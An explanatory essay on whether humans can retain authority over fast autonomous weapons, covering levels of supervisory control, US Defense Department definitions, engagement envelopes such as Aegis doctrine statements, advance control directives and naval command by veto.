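# Can humans keep authority over fast weapons without approving each engagement?

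## Why speed is said to push humans out, and the roles left to them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, can choose and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, arguably fits this definition. Since then, machines have become able to do more tasks this way, and to do them faster.

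The dispute is about whether people can keep authority over these weapons when a fight moves too quickly for anyone to approve each engagement. An engagement is one use of force against one target, from the decision to attack through to its effect. Authority means, roughly, that people decide what their weapons may attack, can change that decision, and are accountable for the result.

### The argument from speed

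Military writers often describe a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, or OODA loop for short. Software can cut the observing and orienting to almost nothing. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a US outlet on national security, argued in 2026 that a person at the "decide" step then puts a ceiling on the whole cycle, which runs at human speed however good the tools around that person are. A rival who removes the person has no such ceiling, and the contributor puts the difference between the two at orders of magnitude. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

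1. Incoming threats, or a rival's weapons, act faster than a person can decide.
2. A side whose weapons wait for approval therefore loses to a side whose weapons do not.
3. Neither side will accept that, and each expects the other to reason the same way.
4. So each side removes the approval, and human authority over the use of force goes with it.

The argument's first step covers two different situations. A missile in flight sets a deadline. If detecting it, deciding and firing together take longer than the rest of its flight, it arrives before the defender can stop it, however the enemy makes its own decisions. A contest to decide faster than a rival has no fixed deadline, and the slower side can make up for its handicap with numbers, distance or better choices. The argument is therefore stronger for a ship under missile attack than for a staff deciding which convoy to bomb.

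There is some evidence for the competitive pressure in the third step. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that US defence officials have said the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In February 2025, Russia fielded the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly select and attack targets with no link to an operator, though the description of it as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. The Cipher Brief contributor writes only that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling", which is a weaker claim than the argument needs.

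The contributor's hard numbers come from cybersecurity. The Zero Day Clock, a tracker maintained by a coalition of security researchers, measures the mean time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The figures strongly support the case that attackers can act faster than a review process. They are little evidence of how many seconds a gunner has, and the contributor concedes that the case is harder to make where the decision is to kill.

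Even if the first three steps are sound, they show only that approval of each engagement will disappear. Concluding that authority will disappear too requires a further premise, usually left unstated, that approving each engagement is the only way to hold authority over a weapon. A captain might decide, for example, that the ship's gun may fire only at fast objects closing on the ship from the north, and only for the next hour. The captain approves no single shot but still determines much of what the gun will do. The real disagreement is over whether the captain has determined enough. The Cipher Brief contributor does not seem to hold the premise either. Where human review has become a formality, the article recommends slowing the system or narrowing its scope until review is real, or else admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls and the lines of responsibility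 to match.

### In, on and out of the loop

These arrangements are commonly named for the human's place in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets with no person able to intervene in time. The terms are useful but coarse, and critics complain that they don't specify what a person in each position is able to do.

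Engineers had drawn finer distinctions long before, outside weapons research. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied supervisory control of remotely operated vehicles with mechanical arms. In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, but does not carry out each action. An operator on the surface might program an arm to take a nut off a bolt, start the routine, and keep a hand near the stop button. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, from a person who does the whole task to a computer that acts alone.

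Three of those levels matter most for fast weapons. At level 5, the computer selects an action and performs it if a person approves. At level 6, it performs the action unless a person stops it within a given time. At level 7, it acts and informs the person afterwards. These descriptions follow the wording used by GSAW (2020), a workshop on the ground systems that control spacecraft. Versions of the scale differ on the lower levels, but the one that the aviation safety site SKYbrary printed for air traffic controllers also requires approval at level 5 and limits the time to stop the action at level 6.

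A level 5 weapon needs its operator's approval to fire, whereas a level 6 weapon fires unless the operator vetoes it in time. Moving to level 6 therefore means that the weapon will fire even if the operator is distracted, dead or undecided. It also means that the delay before firing depends on the length of the veto window instead of the operator's speed. Designers can make that window as short as they like, but a shorter window gives the operator less time to notice a mistake.

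### Sharkey's levels, and a ship's gun

Noel Sharkey adapted this kind of scale to the use of force in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, and had set out the approach in a book chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016). The chapter proposed classifying weapons by the level of supervisory control a person has over them, instead of as autonomous or semi-autonomous. The scale has five levels, and Sharkey assesses each one. The table applies them to a gun that defends a ship against missiles.

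| Sharkey's level | The ship's gun at this level | Nearest level on the 1978 scale | Loop term | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person chooses the target and attacks | The gunner studies the radar picture, picks out a missile and fires | 1 | In the loop | The ideal, given full awareness and time to deliberate |
| 2. The computer offers alternatives | The computer lists several radar contacts; the gunner chooses one and fires | 2 | In the loop | Acceptable if the gunner really deliberates |
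| 3. The computer chooses and a person approves | The computer picks one contact; the gun fires when the gunner presses "approve" | 5 | In the loop | Unacceptable |
| 4. The computer chooses and a person may veto | The computer picks one contact; the gun fires after a few seconds unless the gunner presses "stop" | 6 | On the loop | Unacceptable |
| 5. The computer chooses and attacks | The gun fires at whatever the computer classes as a missile; the gunner learns of it afterwards | 7 or above | Out of the loop | Unacceptable |

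Sharkey rejects even level 3, the human in the loop, which the speed argument treats as the safeguard under threat. The reason is psychological. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. The slow kind fails easily under stress or time pressure. The fast kind suppresses doubt and leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. A gunner who presses "approve" on every recommendation is in the loop but contributes very little. In Sharkey's view, a timed veto has the same psychological problem and also undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead by default.

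The defenders of fast weapons depart from the speed argument by denying that authority requires approving each engagement. Sharkey also departs from it, but because he thinks such approval is not enough. He holds that at the time of a specific attack, the commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area, be able to perceive changes since the planning, take an active mental part, have time to deliberate, and be able to call the attack off quickly. If all of these conditions are necessary, humans cannot keep control without attending to each attack, and speed does push them out.

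That standard fits some engagements better than others. Some of Sharkey's examples involve people on the ground whose status is in doubt, such as a man with a rifle who turns out to be shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. A missile flying low over the sea toward a warship raises fewer such doubts. They return when a radar contact might be an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and the gunner has the least time to resolve them. Sharkey illustrates what a hurried veto can lead to with the Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US F/A-18, killing three airmen.

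Both scales grade a person's part in one engagement at a time, so they also leave out the captain who decided beforehand which sector the gun may fire into. Nor do they cover a supervisor who cannot save the first wrong target but can switch the gun off before it fires at the second.

### The American definitions

Policy debates most often cite the definitions in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). These definitions depend on who selects the target, and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. They still supply the working vocabulary, although President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

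The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may do much of the remaining work, including tracking, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and homing in. The Congressional Research Service equates this category with the human in the loop, but the match is loose, because an operator who selects a group has not approved an attack on each target in it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class such as one model of tank. Just Security extends the example to a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt them down one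 by one.

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an ...". Its directive's glossary expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let operators step in and end engagements. The Congressional Research Service instead describes autonomous weapons as "human out of the loop" and contrasts them with supervised ones. Under the directive's definition, a ship's gun that picks its own targets is autonomous even if a gunner watches every shot and can stop the gun. People who disagree about banning autonomous weapons may therefore be talking about different weapons.

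Under the definition of a supervised weapon, operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a weaker requirement than being able to prevent any given wrong shot. If a gun fired once at a friendly aircraft and its crew then shut it down, the gun might still meet the definition, depending on what counts as unacceptable. The department also exempts some supervised weapons from the extra senior review that it requires for most other autonomous weapons. The exemption covers weapons that defend ships, bases and the like against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and similar threats.

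Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous also depends on the orders its operators follow. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But operators in the field make the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A commander short of time could therefore switch the same aircraft from semi-autonomous to autonomous use by changing only the orders.

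All these categories fall under one general requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that it requires human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. American policy therefore already rejects the premise that authority requires approval of every engagement. This is one government's definition of judgment, and whether judgment of this kind works remains an open question.

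### Four ways to keep authority without approving each shot

People who accept that approving each engagement is too slow, but want to keep humans in charge, have four proposals. One is for commanders to set an engagement envelope before the fight. The envelope limits what the weapon may attack, where, when, how often and under which conditions. For the ship's gun, this could mean a minimum speed for targets, a sector of sky and a cap on the number of rounds.

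Another role left to humans is the veto. Navies call this command by negation, a rule under which a subordinate or a machine acts as planned unless a superior forbids it. The gun shows the gunner its target and fires unless the gunner objects.

A gunner who monitors the system follows how it is behaving and suspends it, or tightens its limits, when it starts to go wrong. This is less demanding in any one second than approving each shot, but more demanding over the whole watch.

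The last proposal is modeled on how armies treat junior officers. Under mission command, commanders state the purpose and the limits and let subordinates decide how to carry out the order. If the subordinate is a machine, a ship's captain would order it to keep missiles off the ship until the convoy is through the strait, and would be responsible for what it does.

Real systems combine these roles. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask the operator for more input. It also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A captain may set the gun's sector, leave a gunner with a stop button, have a second officer watch for malfunctions, and still answer to the fleet for the outcome. This makes it hard to tell from the record which control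 prevented a mistake. If such a gun does not fire on an airliner, the gunner may have stopped it, or a speed limit that someone entered before the ship left port may have ruled the airliner out as a target.

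## Setting the limits of an engagement in advance

When a captain approves a target speed limit in port, it applies to every contact the ship later encounters. The captain cannot know which contacts those will be, but has decided what kind of object the ship's gun may fire at. Defenders of engagement envelopes regard this as a human decision to use force, made earlier than a gunner's approval would be and covering a whole class of engagements.

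### The case for deciding earlier

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, objects to classifying weapons by who is in the loop at the last moment. How involved humans seem to be depends on where the account of the process starts. An account that starts when the weapon detects its target includes no people, while one that starts with the planning includes the people who chose the weapon, the place, the hours and the permitted targets. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018) calls this arrangement "human-starts-the-loop", because the weapon does nothing until a person has set its parameters and switched it on.

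The National Interest article extends the term to an ordinary land mine, because someone chose its trigger weight and where to bury it. If a mine qualifies, starting the loop is not enough to show that people have authority over what follows.

The case for setting limits in advance is stronger when it compares the quality of the two decisions. A captain who writes limits the day before has time to consult lawyers, charts and intelligence reports, while a gunner under missile attack has seconds to decide. This comparison depends on a distinction between judgment over the use of force and control over the weapon. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, draws that distinction. Like Sharkey, the American delegation thinks an operator who approves strikes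 by reflex exercises little judgment, but it concludes that people can build their judgment into the automation itself.

The delegation also claims that automatic functions can carry out human intentions better than manual control does. Its example is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot wants. The example is sound but easy, because pilots almost never want to fly into the ground. The rule therefore has hardly any exceptions, and a needless pull-up usually does little harm. An order to shoot at fast, low objects does have exceptions, and a shot can't be taken back. The claim therefore holds for a weapon only to the extent that its rules match what the commander wants, including the exceptions.

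### The parameters of an envelope

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes a scheme from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross that sorts limits on autonomous weapons into three groups. Commanders can limit the weapon's parameters, limit the environment in which they use it, or keep a person interacting with it during use. An envelope consists of limits from the first two groups.

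Setting limits in advance begins with the type of target. The weapon has to recognise that type by a signature, a measurable trait that sets it apart. In the usual method, as Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with a library of approved targets and does not attack if nothing matches. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the example of CAPTOR, a torpedo that the US Navy moored in deep water from 1979. Its sonar listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The best signatures are ones that civilians do not share, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. Deveraux suggests that commanders could rule out wheeled military vehicles as targets, because a weapon could easily confuse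 them with civilian ones.

A ship's radar often shows only where an object is and how it moves, not what it is, so the limits are based on speed, altitude and bearing. Each limit alone excludes little, but together they exclude most objects, because few fly both fast and low while heading straight for a warship from the direction of the enemy.

Area and duration matter most for weapons that search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A later design, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), could search a box of 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, defense leaders thought the risk of wrong attacks was too high, especially in wider or longer searches. At the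 other extreme, a weapon can be confined to a small area that is itself a lawful target, such as an enemy headquarters complex. The United States compares this to firing artillery at the complex.

A cap on the number of shots limits how many mistakes the weapon can make before a person has to review the situation, though it doesn't prevent the first one. Exclusions protect objects that would otherwise match the target description, such as aircraft that transmit a civil identification code or anything above a crowded city.

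Finally, the envelope has to specify when the authority ends. The simplest condition is a set hour, but events can also end it. The United States counts an attack on an authorised target as unintended if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have agreed a cease-fire. The Department of Defense's requirement to break off or get new input is meant partly for such cases. Deveraux points out that this burdens units with poor communications, since they may have no way to renew an order. They may also have no way to cancel one after a cease-fire, because the news has to get through, whereas a timer in the weapon runs out even if nobody can reach it.

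### Aegis, where the crew writes the rules

The best-described working example is Aegis, the combat system that connects the radar and weapons of more than eighty US warships. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes it based on a visit to the Navy's training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. A computer called Command and Decision controls the system by following short programs, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that set how it responds to contacts of a given description. When no statement is active, the crew does everything by hand. Each active statement puts the contacts it covers under one of three degrees of automation.

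| Setting | The computer's part | What a person must do before a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the radar contact | Target it, work out how to hit it, and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Make the final decision and fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any contact that meets the parameters | Nothing, though a person can step in to stop it |

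Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, and only Auto-Special puts the human on the loop. The crew can also use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning, so the captain does not have to choose one human role for the whole ship.

Months before the ship sails, a board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis starts writing the statements. It studies the planned missions, the intelligence and the region, and recommends them for the captain to approve. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the statements against the real traffic, with the weapons disabled, to find out whether anything in the area would trigger a shot in peacetime. This is safe because a hardware switch keeps current from reaching the weapons unless someone has inserted a key and turned it from red to green.

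Only the captain may activate doctrine, unless the captain's written orders delegate that power to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information center. *Battle Orders*, a US Navy training presentation, likewise urges captains to state in their orders how much latitude this officer has to release weapons. It also recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses for ships that may pass quickly from quiet waters into combat.

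Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that he had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active. He thought manual control works well against one or two missiles but fails when a crew is fighting small boats, controlling aircraft and facing missiles from several directions at once. In such a saturation attack, there are more simultaneous threats than the defence can handle one by one. Galluch put the watch at ten or twelve people, while the radar can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). For a saturation attack, a captain prepares a package of doctrine statements that one button activates.

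Scharre watched a crew fire on a simulated contact in each setting. Firing by hand took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and in Auto-Special the missiles launched within a few seconds. But even in Auto-Special, the crew kept the key on red until the contact had appeared and Galluch had ordered them to turn it. A person therefore still acted before the shot, although this is the one setting that doesn't require it. In a real saturation attack, the key would presumably have to stay on green, leaving the captain's earlier decision as the only human control.

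Scharre distinguishes Aegis by whose intentions its rules express. In 2003, the crews of the Army's Patriot batteries had a handful of modes, with rules that designers had written years before. The operators who later shot down friendly aircraft were relying on what those designers had foreseen. An Aegis captain has approved the statements, seen them tested in the same waters and chosen when to activate them. This is a good reason to think that the authority in an envelope belongs to whoever wrote it, and that a commander who only selects a factory setting is mostly exercising the designers' authority.

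### Phalanx, where the designers set most of them

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range against missiles that have got past its other defenses. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, lists it with Aegis and Patriot among systems that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. Phalanx has a much narrower envelope than Aegis because it is a single weapon with a single purpose, and its short range limits the area it can cover more firmly than any order could. The captain's main decision is when to let it run automatically.

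Phalanx should do badly on Scharre's test, because engineers shaped its rules more than the captain did. ARI worries more generally that the conditions for oversight are largely settled once a military has fielded a system, and it wants officials to review the design before they award the contract. But few people object to Phalanx. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, by the US research organisation CNA, rates the risk of collateral damage as relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles and torpedoes. Apparently a commander does not need to have written the rules if there is very little the weapon could wrongly hit. That depends on the ship's location, since the same gun could hit more things by mistake near a busy airport.

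### One envelope and three contacts

Scharre gives no actual settings for Aegis, so the values here are illustrative. A captain is escorting a convoy through a strait and expects missiles from the north. The captain gives a short-range gun the following rules, with earlier rules overriding later ones.

1. If it is before 14:00 or after 15:00, or the captain has cancelled this order, then hold fire.
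2. If the gun has already engaged four contacts under this order, then hold fire until the captain renews it.
3. If the contact is outside the arc from 330° to 030°, then hold fire.
4. If the contact transmits a civil or friendly identification code, then hold fire.
5. If the contact is within 2 kilometres, below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres per second and on course to pass within 200 metres of the ship, then fire until it is destroyed or turns away.
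6. In all other cases, hold fire and show the contact to the gunner.

Three contacts come within 2 kilometres during the hour.

| | First contact | Second contact | Third contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Anti-ship missile | Airliner climbing from a coastal airport | Friendly fighter with battle damage |
| Time | 14:20 | 14:25 | 14:40 |
| Bearing | 010° | 350° | 005° |
| Altitude | 10 m | 1,500 m | 60 m |
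| Speed | 290 m/s | 130 m/s | 240 m/s |
| Course | At the ship | Over the ship | At the ship |
| Identification code | None | Civil | None |
| The gun | Fires | Holds fire | Fires |

The missile meets every condition, and the gun fires about seven seconds before the missile would hit. The airliner fails the conditions for transponder code, altitude and speed. If its transponder failed, the other two limits would still protect it. In a case like this, a rule may do better than a person. Scharre thinks that a system following well-written doctrine would not have fired on the Iranian airliner that the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988.

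The fighter also meets every condition. Its pilot is flying low to escape pursuers, and enemy fire has knocked out the radio and the transponder. The sensors are accurate, the software works, and the gun operates exactly as the captain specified in an order signed before the fighter was hit.

Better rules could save this pilot, but they would have drawbacks. If the captain raised the minimum speed to 260 metres per second, the gun would not fire on the fighter, but it would also let through any missile that flies at 250. Ordering friendly aircraft to return only from the south would protect only the pilots who had received the order and could still follow it. A gunner who had heard that a fighter was missing might hold fire, but nobody thought to include that fact in the rules.

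### Advance control directives

Patients have long used advance care directives to state which treatments to give or withhold if they can no longer decide for themselves. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a military counterpart, the advance control directive, for periods when machines act too fast for people to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. She argues that slow, reflective reasoning cannot be hurried, so commanders should do it beforehand.

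Most of the proposal is about preparation. The commander works through scenarios with lawyers, technologists, simulation experts and experienced operators. In simulation, they slow down fast events enough for people to weigh each decision, and speed up slow ones. The signed directive then describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it works, the authorised missions and their limits, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It also separates the behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for from what the commander has authorised, and specifies the records the machine must keep. An envelope is only one part of this document, and the rest shows who decided on the limits and what they knew.

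Devitt applies medicine's test of valid consent to military authorisation. Just as a patient who agreed on the basis of misleading information has not really consented, a commander who saw only part of the relevant facts has not really authorised what the machine does. A captain's signature would not meet this standard if the captain approved a package of rules without understanding how they interact. Devitt argues that any use of such weapons that armies consider justified ought to have a directive behind it, not that armies should use them.

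Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. Medical researchers have gathered considerable evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients and doctors struggle to discuss the possibilities in enough depth, and clinical conditions change quickly. She replies that militaries can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. The first point is reasonable. The second has a drawback as well as a benefit, because a gun following rules cannot notice, as a doctor at the bedside can, that its instructions were never meant for the case at hand.

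### Varying the control with the weapon and its setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, accept limits set in advance but seldom allow them to replace a person at the time of attack. They wrote for the committee that Sharkey chairs, and they adopt his five levels of human control with small changes. They think a single standard for all weapons will be either too loose or too strict. They consider the Dutch government's view, that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, too loose. Control through planning may suit targets that are already known and can be located, but it helps little with targets that turn up later and does not protect civilians who wander into the area. Requiring the same strict control of every weapon would ban systems such as Phalanx, whose lawfulness nobody had disputed.

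Amoroso and Tamburrini's solution also consists of if-then rules. They want states to agree on rules that determine how much control people must keep, whereas the captain's rules determine when the gun fires. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. By default, a person must choose each target, with or without suggestions from the computer. A person need only approve the machine's choice if humans fixed the targets during planning, or if there are no civilians, as in a desert or on the high seas. A veto is enough only for purely defensive weapons, such as Phalanx. A weapon that loiters, swarms or has learned its behaviour from data is harder to predict, which counts toward stricter control.

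They reject an envelope that nobody supervises, unless its limits of space and time are so tight that every targeting decision clearly traces back to a person. They illustrate the distinction with guided missiles. An operator who fires a salvo at a particular line of enemy tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But if the operator draws a box on the map and a missile such as the British Brimstone looks for tanks inside it, the missile chooses the targets. The Royal Air Force reached a similar view in 2007, when it asked for a laser-guided version of Brimstone that would let a person pick the target, because the original did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

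This distinction is less sharp than it looks, as Amoroso and Tamburrini partly admit when they call the box a borderline case. A box can be shrunk until it holds only the line of tanks, and they don't say how small it must be before the operator, rather than the missile, is choosing the targets. They are more convincing when they ask about the setting first, because the captain's six rules, with the same numbers, would be reasonable in an empty strait but reckless beside an airport.

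### The case nobody foresaw

The main objection to envelopes is that whoever writes the rules does so before the event and cannot have considered every object that will fit them, such as a friendly fighter. Scharre, who admires the way the Navy runs Aegis, supplies much of the evidence. When a crew tests doctrine statements with the weapons disabled, it learns how they behave in peacetime traffic. In war, the crew will face combinations of circumstances it has never met, and an enemy who looks for gaps in the rules. That enemy can exploit a gap repeatedly until a person notices and rewrites the rule.

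Defenders reply that narrow limits and short durations keep the risk of unforeseen events small. In a simple model, objects that fit the rules but should be spared appear independently, at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. In an envelope with area *A* and duration *T*, an average of *rAT* such objects will appear, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). If the average is 0.5 for an envelope of 100 square kilometres and ten hours, the chance is 39 percent. With the same *r*, an envelope of 25 square kilometres and one hour has an average of 0.0125, and the chance falls to about 1.2 percent.

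The reply leaves out the real targets that a smaller envelope misses. In the model, if the enemy's launchers are scattered over the same ground, the weapon also finds one-fortieth as many of them. It makes fewer mistakes because it attacks less often, and the proportion of its attacks that are mistakes stays the same. Ship defence avoids this problem. A missile that threatens a ship has to come to it, so a small zone around the ship misses hardly any real targets, and a captain who activates the rules only when an attack seems likely loses little by keeping them active for a short time. The reply is therefore strong for Aegis and Phalanx and much weaker for a weapon like LOCAAS, which is useful only if it can search widely.

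Deveraux expects cheap drones to revive that second kind of weapon. In one of his scenarios, commanders send drones deep into enemy territory, where communications are poor, to hunt for command posts. The drones recognise a command post by its tents and heavy radio emissions. A field hospital also has tents and radios, so the drones could mistake it for a command post. The search may be long and covers a large area, and nobody can count on calling the drones back.

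## Letting the weapon act unless a human stops it

The main attraction of a veto is that the damaged fighter that met all the captain's rules could still survive if someone on the ship recognised it in time and stopped the gun. The captain's limits stay in force, while a gunner who may know things the limits don't cover watches the contacts and can overrule the gun.

Advocates see the veto as a way to involve a person without delaying the shot. Under the captain's rules, the gun holds its fire until a missile is within 2 kilometres. A missile detected at 10 kilometres and travelling at 290 metres per second takes about 28 seconds to reach that distance. The gunner can veto the shot at any point in that time, when the gun would be waiting anyway. If the gunner never responds, the gun still defends the ship.

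Some people who worry more about mistaken attacks than about delay also want live supervision. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary on the legal news site JURIST, calls for a human to supervise such weapons throughout their operation and be able to intervene, because AI has weaknesses such as racial and gender bias.

### The naval origin of command by negation

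Navies have run fleets this way for decades, with people as the subordinates. A carrier group may face aircraft, submarines and surface ships at once, so the US Navy's composite warfare doctrine lets its commander assign each kind of threat to a subordinate warfare commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Maritime Operations* (2018) instructs the subordinate to take the required action "without delay" and keep the senior officer informed. The senior officer can overrule the subordinate, an arrangement called control by negation, or command by veto in allied navies. According to CNA, the purpose is to have a command structure that reacts quickly and can survive in combat.

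Captain Stuart Landersman, a destroyer squadron commander, devised composite warfare in the late 1970s. The Navy already had a separate commander for air defence, and Landersman extended the idea to submarines and surface ships. Captain P. J. Doerr defended the doctrine in the U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986). He expected fast weapons to cut the time for decisions to "tens of minutes" in a war with the Soviet fleet, and thought no one person could keep detailed control at that pace. He thought exercises in the Pacific in 1981, 1983 and 1985 had validated the doctrine, but conceded that the Navy had seldom tried it in realistic conditions.

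Navies worked this way before it became doctrine. Ziegenfuss (2021), in *Employing the US Navy’s Composite Warfare Commander Construct*, traces the practice to Admiral Ernest King, who led the US Navy in the Second World War and wanted subordinates to use their initiative. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, gives a more practical explanation. Before radar, a captain could follow a fight from the bridge and sleep a few metres away. Radar and sonar then produced more information than anyone could combine on the bridge, so navies set up operations rooms. Aircraft and guided weapons made fights so fast that no captain could stay available and well informed around the clock. Captains began to let warfare officers decide on the use of weapons while the captain was present. An officer who announces an intention may assume the captain approves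 unless the captain objects.

The Australian article treats automatic firing by Aegis as an extension of this practice. But it also describes command by veto as mainly defensive or procedural, where a trained and trusted officer carries out preplanned responses. Australian captains never delegate the launch of strike weapons to a warfare officer. American doctrine also keeps power projection, including strikes ashore, under the senior officer's close control. The naval precedent supports a veto over a gun that defends a ship, but offers little support for a veto over drones that hunt for command posts, because navies control such attacks more tightly even when the subordinate is human.

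### When the subordinate is a machine

A machine can carry out a planned response quickly and in the same way every time, but that is only one part of a subordinate's job. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Maritime Operations* (2025) advises subordinates who are unsure of their commander's intent, "If in doubt, ask." An officer who cannot make sense of a contact will often slow down, ask for another look or sound uncertain, and the captain will notice. A machine handles an odd contact as fast as an ordinary one, and it can report doubt only if its designers gave it a way to measure doubt.

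Designers can do that to some extent. The captain's rules already passed the gunner any contact that did not qualify, and software that scores how closely a contact resembles a missile can do the same with contacts that score low. But the contacts that most need a second look may score high, as the damaged fighter would have. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, count brittleness and literalism among the problems of excessive automation. The system may fail to handle a new kind of event, or work poorly near the edge of the conditions it was built for.

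The ship also loses a second human opinion. When a warfare officer proposes firing on a friendly aircraft, the attack goes ahead only if the officer and the captain are both wrong. When a machine proposes it, the gunner may be the only person who considers the contact, and may have only seconds to do so, whereas Doerr's commanders had tens of minutes.

According to the Australian article, command by veto relies on a shared tactical understanding between the captain and the officer. They can build it through training and long watches together. It is less clear how a gunner could build it with a machine. Bakx (2026) notes in *System Literacy* that people could once master a machine with visible workings and clear boundaries, and that AI has blurred those boundaries. A gunner who can't predict what the system will do will struggle to tell a mistake from a correct decision that looks strange.

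NATO also advises commanders not to tighten their control at once when subordinates make occasional mistakes, because command depends on trust. This advice is sensible for people but poor for a machine with fixed rules. An officer who has nearly fired on a friendly aircraft will probably be more careful next time, while the machine will treat the next identical contact the same way until somebody changes its rules.

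### Stopping a shot, a missile or a mode

Discussions of the veto often conflate three powers: forbidding a launch, aborting a weapon in flight, and switching off the automatic mode.

Stopping the gun before it fires prevents all the harm from that engagement and saves the ammunition, but the gunner has to judge the contact in time. A gunner who objects by mistake can withdraw the objection, though by then the incoming missile will be closer and there may be no time left to hit it.

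A supervisor who can abort a weapon in flight has more time to veto the attack. This works only if the weapon has a data link and some way to destroy or divert itself, so it doesn't work for a gun whose shells have neither. An abort does not bring back the interceptor, prevent its debris from falling on something, or reassure a pilot who has seen the launch and is about to shoot back. The crew that fired the weapon may not have the power to abort it. When an Australian ship launches a Tomahawk cruise missile, higher headquarters has planned and approved the mission, and the ship has no responsibility for where the missile goes once it is over land.

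The number of weapons in the air also matters. Cummings and colleagues report an experiment in which operators supervised simulated Tomahawk missiles through high-level instructions, without steering them by hand. The operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast paces. A person who had only seconds per interceptor to choose which ones to abort would presumably start to struggle with fewer weapons.

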